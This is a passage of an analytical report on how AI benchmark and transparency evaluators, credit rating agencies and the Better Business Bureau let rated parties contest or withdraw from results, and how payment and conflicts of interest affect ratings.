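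OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It reported serious flaws in at least 59 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its rivals' models, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

The flaws were real, but OpenAI looked for them among its own model's failures. METR had warned about this kind of one-sided search in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. o3 may have passed some tests with bad code, and this part of the audit could not have found those cases. The bias did less harm than it could have, because OpenAI used the audit to abandon the benchmark rather than to claim a higher score on it.

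Any developer could have done the same audit, because the tasks and tests are public, but getting other companies to act on it would have been harder. OpenAI had helped select the tasks, it could pay engineers to review them, and its published scores had helped make the benchmark important. An academic who found the same flaws could publish them but couldn't withdraw a leading model from the benchmark.

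Outsiders' criticisms do sometimes get attention. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI’s Blockchain Benchmark* describes an audit of EVMbench, which OpenAI had launched with the investment firm Paradigm. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The security firm OpenZeppelin carried out the audit and found errors in the method and signs of contamination. It had an advantage over most critics because it checks smart contracts professionally.

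AI is making audits easier for people without such expertise. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of AI agents that checks individual tasks for missing information and faulty grading, and reports results from running it on 168 benchmarks. In October 2026 Epoch started its own benchmark audit program, which Stewart (2026) presents in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

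But outsiders who find an error can't correct it themselves. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that Koyejo and Truong, who study benchmark flaws, hope to work with the organizations that run benchmarks to correct or remove bad ones. If an organization declines, the researchers can only publish their criticism.

Outsiders can't check most of FrontierMath for errors, because Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems. A reader noticed a meaningless formula in the first public example problem, and after the problem's author confirmed the mistake, Epoch's website had a corrected version. If a rival of OpenAI suspects that one of the other 326 problems has a wrong answer, it has to persuade Epoch, without seeing the official solution, to search for the error.

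## AI evaluations with published rules for reply and withdrawal

Arena's rules contain no procedure for disputing a score, and OpenAI's rivals can't read the answers to FrontierMath. Some other evaluators publish rules on who may reply to a draft, object to a result or withdraw before publication. These rules treat the companies being tested more evenly, but they take time to follow, and some companies benefit from them much more than others.

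### Stanford's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. It has 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used to train its model. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. They then send every company its draft scores, which it can contest before publication.

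The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), used public information. All ten companies replied, and eight contested scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) instead used companies' reports on themselves, and the researchers then discussed the scores with the companies by email and video call. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. Seven companies filed reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others.

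| Edition | Companies scored | Time to reply | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Two weeks | Companies contested 8.75 scores on average and gained 1.25 points |
| 2024 | 14 | Several weeks | New disclosures, in reports and replies, added 14.2 points on average |
| 2025 | 13 | One week for a first reply, then further discussion | Companies updated 18.9 indicators on average and gained 9.71 points |

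The 2023 figures come closest to showing how often companies caught a mistake. If both averages cover the same eight companies, about one in seven objections succeeded.

The later gains are larger because companies could also earn points by publishing something new. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models for the first time. In such cases the earlier score was right, and the company then became more transparent, which is what the researchers wanted. The equivalent on a test of a model's abilities would be to let a developer retrain the model after seeing its result.

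In 2025 all 13 companies received draft scores and had the same week to reply, but they don't seem to have benefited equally. The average gain of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that filed reports, because scores are whole numbers and a total gain of 68 points would give that average for seven companies, while no whole-number total would give it for 13. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished third with 66. Without that gain it would have scored 47, one point more than the final score of Anthropic, which filed no report.

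The seven companies that filed reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Much of that gap probably reflects how open the companies already were, since a secretive company is less likely to file a long report about itself. But Wan and colleagues also conclude that scores depend considerably on companies' effort.

The researchers tried to make up for the missing reports by having an AI agent search for information about the six companies alongside the human team. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on an average of 8. The team's mistakes were mostly failures to find a disclosure, which can only lower a score. A company that doesn't reply is therefore likely to get too low a score unless the evaluator does the extra searching.

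Declining to take part can also help a company. Cohere and Inflection had scores in 2023, declined to file reports in 2024, and dropped out of the ranking. Inflection had been one of the three lowest scorers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the share of contacted companies that agreed to file reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The researchers still scored six of the companies that did not agree, including Anthropic and Mistral. Ten others, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, got no score, though the paper does disclose that they did not take part.

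The exchange with companies is slow. The researchers finished their first round of scoring in August 2025 and published in December, when the results described models that the companies had chosen in May. Critics get no draft, so someone who thinks a vague disclosure didn't deserve its point has to wait for publication. The published reports include the disclosures, so critics can then check the score against the evidence.

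### MLPerf and review by competitors

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, organizes it. Companies submit their own results, and the other submitters review them.

This relies on competitors to find errors that make a chipmaker's results look better than they are. Competitors have a strong motive to report that a result is too fast, while the chipmaker itself has little.

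Competitors may also object in order to damage a rival. Under MLPerf's rules, reviewers are supposed to discuss a problem with the company concerned after filing an objection, and the process is not meant "to litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors". The submitters can still exclude a result by a two-thirds vote, rounded up, if they judge it deceptive or "not of interest to the community". In a round with four submitters, three could exclude the fourth's result. The second ground is vague enough to worry a small company whose competitors are voting on its result.

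MLPerf's decisions don't set precedents, so the same problem could have a different outcome in the next round. In a 2022 discussion on MLPerf's GitHub page, submitters, who are also the judges, argued over late entries and whether to allow a grace period. One wanted all the submitters to reach a consensus to avoid future votes, and doubted that the rule against precedents would matter much in the next round. Another pointed out that MLPerf was usually generous to newcomers, but that the submitters with the problem this time weren't newcomers.

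MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and approved test partners to submit results for review. Anyone else who runs the benchmark and publishes a result must disclose that it is unverified. A customer who doubts a published speed can run the test but, unlike a submitter, can't file an objection.

Competitors are also unlikely to report faults that help all of them. If a benchmark made every system look faster than it would be in ordinary use, no submitter would gain much by pointing this out. The problem would probably be worse in safety testing, where developers may share an interest in lenient standards and would have to show each other confidential material for review.

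### Withdrawals from the Vals legal reports

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products for particular industries, published a comparison of legal AI tools in February 2025. Vendors took part voluntarily and provided technical support, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI*. Vendors could also withdraw before publication.

LexisNexis, a large legal information company, withdrew from Vals AI's legal AI benchmark study. It told Artificial Lawyer that a significant upgrade to its product had made the analysis out of date and inaccurate (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Readers knew that a result was missing because the study's announcement had named LexisNexis as a participant (*Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*, LegalTechTalk). Legal IT Insider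 predicted that people would take the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a damning verdict on the company's results.

The company's explanation may well be true, since AI products change quickly and vendors don't want customers to judge a new version by an old one's score. But a vendor whose old version had come first would have had much less reason to withdraw it. The withdrawal is therefore some evidence that the result was disappointing, though it doesn't show how poor the result was.

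Vals AI's second report, *VLAIR* (October 2025), compares four products, Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions about US law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing. Vendors that had signed up for legal research as part of the first study chose not to appear. One of them, vLex, withdrew before the final results came out. According to an article on Xira, vLex's reason was that the benchmark did not suit enterprise AI tools.

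According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), a major vendor, and possibly more than one, joined the study but later chose to keep its scores private. The article doesn't name the company, which may or may not have been vLex. For most readers, this was close to the silent withdrawal METR offered four AI developers. A law firm that uses a product missing from the results can't tell whether the vendor refused the test, disliked the method or did badly.

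The withdrawals don't change how the remaining products rank, because each is scored on its own answers. But they do affect any general conclusion about AI and lawyers. If the vendors with the weakest results tended to withdraw, the remaining products make legal AI as a whole look better than it is.

Some companies complained that the three months between testing and publication made the scores meaningless. The objection is fair, but it also gives any vendor a respectable reason to withdraw. Vals could set a withdrawal deadline before vendors learn their scores, so that participation stays voluntary but vendors can't leave because of their results. Vendors might then be less willing to join, and Vals needs their cooperation to test their products.

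### Chinese models tested without their developers

A company that lets anyone download its model can't pull out of a test in this way. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without either company's involvement, so the companies couldn't redact or block the findings. They also couldn't warn METR about a faulty setup, as OpenAI did when it reported a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

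The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, also tests Chinese models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models slower, less reliable and more vulnerable than some American ones, and that the Commerce Secretary called reliance on them "dangerous and shortsighted". The head of CAISI's own department has therefore taken a public position against a company CAISI tests, which makes it more important that someone checks for errors that make the Chinese models look worse than they are.

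In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out mistakes in how it was running the model, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also compared its results with those in DeepSeek's technical report. An evaluator can take these steps without giving the developer any power over the text.

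The GPQA check shows that the model answers questions as it should, but not that it performed as well as it could on long tasks with tools. For those tasks, CAISI used a simple standard harness and limited the model to 500,000 or one million weighted tokens, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek might have argued for a larger budget or a different harness, much as OpenAI asks evaluators to try its own coding tool. CAISI estimated that the best US models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and any fault that lowered only the Chinese scores would have exaggerated that lead.

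Checking a test's settings cannot resolve a dispute about what the test measures. For example, CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on how closely its answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A developer with a chance to reply might have questioned the choice of talking points or the way CAISI judged a match.

CAISI has testing agreements with US developers, and its evaluation of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, shows how developers' cooperation can improve testing. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the closed US models with their safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't turn these safeguards off, so the US developers presumably helped. The evaluators ran only some of the hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

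This difference in access affected the comparison before there were any findings to contest. Fewer tests made Kimi K3's score less certain, but not necessarily too low. The US companies helped with testing, but that doesn't mean they could read or change a draft.

None of these evaluations contains a known mistake that a preview would clearly have fixed. That is only weak evidence that previews weren't needed, because the developers who were left out are the people most likely to recognize a bad setting or an unsuitable harness. Those developers can still object after publication, and so can anyone else with the computing power to run a downloadable model on the public tests. CAISI also uses private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat.

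### A survey before the grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critic of the AI industry, surveys AI companies before they are graded. The companies don't pay for their grades. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, mainly from public evidence. The institute emailed them a 35-question survey on April 20, 2026, and gave the evidence to a panel of seven experts on June 3. The panel graded the companies, and the institute published the results in July with the companies' full answers.

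The institute's published method includes no step for showing companies their draft grades. A company can supply missing facts, and the public can read what it told the graders, but it can't bargain over a grade it hasn't seen. The companies Stanford evaluates, by contrast, argue about particular scores in private correspondence. The institute's method has a drawback: if a panelist misunderstands a company's answer, the company can't correct the mistake until the grade is public.

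Answering a survey also gives companies no say over the standards. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company might consider this a political position rather than a safety practice, but saying so in the survey wouldn't remove the indicator.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. Most of the five probably had more safety work to describe, so this doesn't show that answering raised their grades. But answering is one of the 37 indicators, and credit for it could have decided the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which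 scored 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

A company's survey answers can also be used to criticize it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Future of Life Institute reported this as a weakness. The institute also asks companies about financial ties to outside evaluators, and it judges that payments offered by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of their external testing.

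The 2026 report contains an error that companies might have caught in a preview. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table of results but a C+ in the paragraph above it. The table is almost certainly right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the report rounds the other companies' grades down. OpenAI would have had little reason to point out a mistake in its favor, so the error would have had a better chance of being caught if all nine companies had seen a draft.

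## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay in full and on time. S&P, Moody's and Fitch are the largest agencies. S&P's scale has 21 ratings, or notches, from AAA for the safest borrowers to D for those in default. Bonds rated BB+ or lower are speculative, and those rated higher are investment grade. Issuers want high ratings because they make borrowing cheaper, and because regulations restrict some banks, insurers and pension funds to highly rated bonds.

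Credit rating has a much longer record than AI evaluation. Agencies have detailed written procedures for issuers who want to contest a rating. Issuers have also paid for ratings for half a century, so researchers can check whether paying customers got better ratings than their later repayments justified.

### The change in who pays

Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011). Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, investors can read Moody's public ratings for free, but the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that buyers will rely on. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) compares this to a house sale in which the seller hires the appraiser on the buyer's behalf.

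Agencies also sell other services to issuers and investors. Moody's reported $2.3 billion in revenue from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. An issuer that buys both has more business to take elsewhere if it dislikes its rating.

### How an issuer contests a rating

In *Procedures and Methodologies Used to Determine Credit Ratings*, a 2019 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Moody's describes how it reaches a rating:

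1. The issuer asks for a rating, agrees to pay and supplies its accounts. It may also share private plans and forecasts. A separate commercial group handles the fee, which analysts may not discuss with the issuer.
2. A lead analyst checks the information, talks to the issuer's management and recommends a rating.
3. A committee of Moody's staff decides by majority vote. Moody's keeps its membership and votes secret.
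4. The lead analyst tells the issuer, and nobody else outside Moody's, what the rating is and why. The issuer can check a draft of the announcement for factual errors and confidential information.
5. The issuer can appeal if it has material information that the committee did not consider. If the lead analyst and the committee's chair think this could change the result, the committee meets again, and Moody's can delay publication until it has.
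6. Moody's publishes the rating.

S&P Global Ratings (2023) describes a similar process for American cities, hospitals, universities and other public borrowers. These issuers get at least two hours to read the draft report, and they can point out factual errors, confidential details and "misleading" statements. Issuers could ask for reframing by calling a statement misleading, but S&P says the review is not for editorial purposes, and it decides what to change. Issuers can also appeal by arguing that S&P misapplied its own criteria, but S&P rejects appeals that seem intended only to delay publication.

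Appeals mostly push ratings upward, because issuers are unlikely to appeal an undeserved upgrade. CareEdge Global Ratings' *Policy for Appeal by Issuers* makes this explicit by requiring new information that could reduce the risks or add to the strengths the agency has identified. Moody's has an internal procedure that can move a rating in either direction. Before publication, a committee member or certain other employees can ask for a new committee to reconsider the decision.

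Investors have no comparable right. Moody's will consider credible information from sources other than the issuer, so an investor who knows about a hidden debt can report it. But the investor doesn't see the draft and can't appeal, and by the time the rating is public, bond prices may already have moved.

An issuer that never asked for a rating is still in a much better position to contest it than an investor. Moody's invites issuers to take part in every published rating, tells them the result, and doesn't limit appeals to those who pay. CI Ratings (2026) explicitly says that a rated company can appeal before publication whether or not it requested the rating. Every rated company therefore has the formal right to contest its rating, not only customers.

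Customers do have more power to keep a rating from the public. Moody's commits to publishing a decision about an existing public rating even if the issuer disagrees, unless the issuer has relevant new information. It makes no such commitment about first ratings. IIRA, an agency based in Bahrain, publishes a client's first rating only with the client's consent. The client can therefore pay for a rating and keep it unpublished, as AI companies can with unreleased models on Arena.

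| Stage | Issuer that pays | Issuer that did not ask | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Supplies private information and meets analysts | Can choose to take part | Can send information |
| Committee | Cannot attend | Cannot attend | Cannot attend |
| Before publication | Gets notice and usually a draft | Gets notice and usually a draft | Gets nothing |
| Appeal | Can appeal with new information | Can appeal with new information | Cannot appeal |
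| First publication | Can sometimes refuse | Cannot refuse | Has no say |

The EU's main law on rating agencies, Regulation 1060/2009, requires them to give the rated company advance notice (European Union, 2024). The original version gave the company 12 hours. In 2013 the EU lengthened the period and extended the rules to rating outlooks, which indicate where a rating may go next. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, interprets the current rule as requiring at least 24 hours (*Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings*, 2023). The agency has to give notice during the company's working hours, but it can publish sooner if the company confirms that it has found no errors.

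The company can use the notice period to point out factual errors. The notice rule gives it no right to dispute the agency's judgment or block publication, and investors get no notice. The regulation also doesn't cover private ratings that a company orders for its own use.

A longer notice period makes mistakes easier to catch, but it also gives the issuer more time with information that could move the market. S&P prefers to publish its American public-sector reports on the day it sends the draft, so that the issuer doesn't hold confidential information overnight.

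No agency appears to publish figures on how often appeals succeed. Moody's says only that appeals are rare. Stanford's transparency researchers, by contrast, reported how many points companies contested and how many they gained. Even a success rate would be hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that agencies give in easily or that issuers appeal only when they have a good case. One would also need to know whether issuers that won their appeals later defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

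Who hears the appeal could matter too. At Moody's, the original rating committee reconvenes. Under Infomerics' *Policy for Appeal by Issuers/Borrowers*, appeals go to a separate review committee or, for ratings below investment grade, an external one. A new committee has less reason to defend the first decision, but it may also know less about the issuer.

### Shopping, catering and appeals

An issuer can get a better rating without appealing. It can shop, which means getting opinions from several agencies and hiring the most generous. An agency can also cater to its clients by relaxing its standards to win or keep their business.

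Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest, for the same reason that luck inflates the best of several scores on Arena. If an issuer picks the highest of three ratings whose errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one notch, that rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. No agency has changed its rating, so rules about appeals and drafts wouldn't help. Catering, by contrast, makes the agency itself less accurate. An appeal can make a rating more accurate, but if only issuers can appeal, ratings may still be too high on average.

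*Rating Shopping or Catering?* tries to distinguish between the first two explanations in the case of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools many bonds or loans and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even if the underlying loans are risky.

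Tranches with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with just one. If issuers had only been shopping, the opposite should have been true, since a single rating might mean that the other agency had been stricter. The agencies also adjusted their own models' results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They usually approved AAA tranches of the same size, even though they disagreed considerably about the risks. This evidence points to catering, although some issuers were surely shopping as well.

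Shopping can also lead to catering, because an agency that loses a deal to a competitor may ease its terms for later issuers. In 2004, S&P lost a large Mizuho deal to Moody's because S&P had required a cushion against losses at least 10 percent higher than Moody's did. An S&P employee wrote that it was too late to win the deal back, but that "we need to address this now" for future deals.

### What bankers asked for before the 2008 crisis

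The Senate subcommittee's report reproduces many such emails from Moody's and S&P. Most concern CDOs and other bonds backed by home loans, which investment banks designed and brought to the agencies. The subcommittee's investigators found that bankers who complained could often get exceptions.

In February 2007, a Chase banker complained that Moody's would rate a deal three notches lower than another agency. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to the method that "should be a benefit to you folks". In 2006, a Morgan Stanley banker wanted to choose between an old and a new version of S&P's model for a while. An S&P manager resisted, but reminded the banker of past favors. Someone at S&P asked how many millions Morgan Stanley pays S&P, according to an internal email from the same exchange in the exhibits of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs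 Committee.

Exceptions also tended to become precedents. A Moody's analyst complained that after the agency accepted some makeshift fixes for one Credit Suisse deal only, the bank asked for the same treatment on the next.

In at least one case, a bank tied the fee to the rating. In June 2007, Moody's wanted a higher fee than usual for a complicated Merrill Lynch CDO. Merrill Lynch agreed, assuming Moody's would work with it to find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees.

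These bankers could talk to the analysts while the rating was in progress and mention the deals they might bring next, so they didn't need a formal appeal. A company that issues a bond every few years would have had much less leverage.

Two errors at S&P show how unevenly an agency can correct its mistakes. In April 2007 its analysts were rating Vertical, a CDO for UBS, and one tranche was failing S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. They tried several ways to make it pass. A day later they found a mistake that had made the calculation too harsh, and the tranche passed. S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade, three of them AAA. By January 2010 it had downgraded all nine to D.

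The other error made deals look safer than they were. In March 2006 a manager at the investment firm Aladdin Capital Management told S&P about an apparent flaw in its CDO model. The model assumed that two companies in the same region were slightly likely to fail together if they were in different local industries, but not if they were in the same industry. S&P staff already knew about the problem and had decided to fix it the next time they updated the criteria.

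Changing the model would have affected many deals, which was some reason to wait. The Vertical calculation may also have contained a real mistake. But the analysts found it because the deal was failing, and they would have had little reason to search so hard if the deal had passed. METR warned about the same kind of one-sided search in AI testing.

Some banks also influenced who rated their deals. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that several banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals because he examined them too closely, and his former manager confirmed this. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the group that rated CDOs, testified that she had removed analysts from certain banks' deals, but said she did so to protect the analysts from abuse. She couldn't recall ever banning an abusive banker instead.

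The emails are strong evidence that bankers applied pressure and that agencies sometimes gave in, but investigators selected the emails, so we can't tell from them how often this happened. Pressure was also not the only reason the ratings were wrong. Both agencies had too little data on risky mortgages and on what happens when house prices fall. S&P had put the chance that mortgage bonds would default together at 40%, and the former head of its CDO group later said it should have been closer to 80% or 90%. Even an agency with no conflict of interest could have made that mistake.

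### How much payment changes ratings

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. The design is good because Moody's was already charging issuers, so a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, but they rose after the switch and the difference disappeared.

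S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, namely those likely to bring in higher fees and those with lower credit quality. If issuers had just begun to give S&P better information, ratings would probably have risen more broadly. The comparison with Moody's can't show whether S&P had been too strict before 1974 or became too generous afterwards, because it uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark and those may themselves have been too high.

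In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with the ones its own model supported, using 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. In the working paper, they report that the approved tranches were 12.1 percent larger on average.

An analyst can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as when a CDO's managers are unusually skilled. But the CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. One would expect the opposite if the adjustments had added useful information.

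Agencies face another conflict of interest when they sell other services to the issuers they rate. Indian regulators began requiring agencies to disclose this business in 2010, which produced unusually detailed data on who paid whom. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the data to compare agencies that an issuer had hired for other services with agencies that it hadn't. In the working-paper version, the hired agencies' ratings were 0.3 notches higher on average.

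It is uncertain whether buying other services from an agency leads to higher ratings, because an issuer might prefer to buy them from an agency that already thinks well of it. But among issuers with the same rating, those that had paid for other services defaulted more often, so their ratings were probably too high. Even if an issuer buys the services only after getting a generous rating, the agency still profits from having given it.

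Long relationships seem to help issuers as well. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. An issuer may simply learn over the years what its agency looks for.

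Competition from an agency paid by investors can improve the ratings of an agency paid by issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. Afterwards S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk. The market also reacted more to S&P's rating changes, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014). Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, so S&P might have been about to pay closer attention to some of them anyway. In the CDO market, by contrast, competition between two issuer-paid agencies seems to have made both more lenient.

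*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), the most recent comparison, gives less support to the idea that ratings are better when investors pay for them. It compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model led to stricter or more accurate corporate bond ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so who pays can't explain the difference between them.

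This is consistent with the study of S&P's switch, because a large, experienced agency can be better than a small rival and still be more lenient than it would be if investors paid it. Investors also have reasons to want high ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A better rating lets an investor subject to capital rules hold such a bond more cheaply.

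None of these studies observes appeals. Jiang and colleagues, Baghai and Becker, Mählmann, Xia, and Qin and Zhou all work from final ratings. Griffin and Tang can also see the gap between the model and the rating, but not whether anyone asked for the adjustment. The results are good evidence that payment and business ties can make ratings more generous, but they provide no evidence that paying customers win more appeals. An agency that expects an issuer to complain may already rate it generously enough that it has no need to appeal.

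### The case for issuer-pays

Agencies argue that if they were wrong too often, investors would stop trusting their ratings and issuers would then stop paying for them. Their losses after the crisis give this argument some support. Between January 2007 and January 2009, the share prices of Moody's and of S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70 percent, although the whole stock market also fell sharply. But Moody's chief credit officer wrote in October 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", and the losses came after years of record revenue.

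Agencies also argue that issuers give them private information, which makes their ratings more accurate, as Lee et al. (2021) report. This may partly explain why S&P did better than Egan-Jones, but it is a poor explanation for the ratings of long-standing clients. If those companies had better ratings because the agency knew good things about them that the public didn't, they should have defaulted less often than similar companies, but Mählmann found that they didn't.

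The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage bonds and CDOs. The ratings therefore contained useful information, but they could still have been inflated, because higher-rated bonds would default less often even if an agency rated every bond two notches too high.

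Investors seem to allow for some rating inflation. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, reports that investors demand higher yields when an issuer-paid rating is more favorable than an investor-paid one. Mählmann found that investors paid less for bonds from companies that had long relationships with their rating agencies. This reduces what an issuer gains from a generous rating, but the issuer still gains something, because an inflated rating counts the same as any other under a rule that restricts a pension fund to investment-grade bonds.

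### What the 2010 reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 financial crisis, tightened regulation of rating agencies. In 2014 the SEC adopted rules under the act that bar people who sell an agency's services from taking part in rating decisions, though small agencies may be exempted. Agencies must also disclose more about their methods and how their past ratings performed.

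Another rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires agencies to have procedures for "look-back" reviews, which check whether a conflict of interest influenced an analyst's earlier ratings. The obvious case is an analyst who has since gone to work for the rated company. Unlike an issuer's appeal, these reviews can uncover mistakes that favored the issuer. However, they cover only the conflicts of particular employees, not the agency's own interest in keeping a client.

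Congress let issuers keep paying the agencies that rate them. It had considered more radical changes, according to Insurance Journal (2011), and the Senate had backed an amendment aimed at the conflict of interest. Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2011) blamed the House-Senate conference for the missed opportunity. Issuers can still choose which agency to hire and switch to another.

S&P Global Ratings now says it restricts contact between commercial staff and analysts, rotates the analysts assigned to each issuer, and doesn't tie analysts' pay to their ratings. These measures should make it harder for bankers to pressure analysts, as some did before 2008, but they can't stop senior managers from noticing which rating methods lose customers.

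The reforms also did not give investors a right of appeal like the one issuers have. Investors can complain, but an agency may not take the complaint seriously. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that SEC staff asked one agency about an outsider's allegation that a rating had been withdrawn "for self-serving purposes". The agency had not recorded the allegation as a complaint and at first failed to hand over the relevant documents.

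## Review and rating services paid by the businesses they review

Research on consumer reviews deals more directly with corrections than the studies of credit ratings do. Many review services sell membership, advertising or software to the businesses they review, much as Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In several cases, journalists or researchers have examined how a business gets a complaint answered, a review hidden or a product retested, and whether paying helps.

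### Better Business Bureau grades

The Better Business Bureau (BBB) is a network of local nonprofits in North America that take complaints about businesses and grade each business from A+ to F. Businesses can pay annual dues to become "accredited". Local bureaus earn most of their money from these dues, according to Consumerist's *9 Things We Learned About Why Better Business Bureau Ratings Don’t Mean* (2015).

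The Los Angeles Times column *Grading firms on a peculiar curve* (2009) compared the Better Business Bureau's grades for two California restaurants with no complaints against them. Cafe Santorini, which paid the bureau about $350 a year, had an A-plus, while Wolfgang Puck's Spago, which paid nothing, had a poor grade. The next year, some Los Angeles business owners tested the bureau by paying dues for fake companies, and one named after Hamas got an A-minus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better Business Bureau says it will change its rating system* (2010).

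A BBB spokeswoman told Gura (2010), in *Internet rating sites move in on Better Business Bureau*, that accredited businesses, its members, received four extra points. On a 90-point scale, that could turn an A-minus into an A. ABC7 News reported that only accredited businesses could get an A-plus. BBB's reason was that it vetted these businesses and they agreed to its standards, but this argument is weakened by the vetting's failure to catch the business listed as Hamas.

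But four points are far too few to explain the change in Carmen Tellez's grade. Tellez ran a company that supplied clowns for parties, and her grade rose from C-minus to A-plus within 24 hours of BBB receiving her $395. On BBB's current scale, that rise takes at least 23 points.

A more likely explanation is that members could deal with complaints and non-members often couldn't. BBB currently gives a business up to 40 of 100 points for answering complaints. A business that loses all 40 can score at most 60, which is a D-minus. If the 2010 formula had similar weights, the chance to answer a complaint was worth about ten times as many points as the membership bonus. Business owners had said that seeing and addressing complaints was difficult or impossible without paying dues. Tellez said that the telemarketers who pressed her to join for two years would not tell her about any complaints against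 her company.

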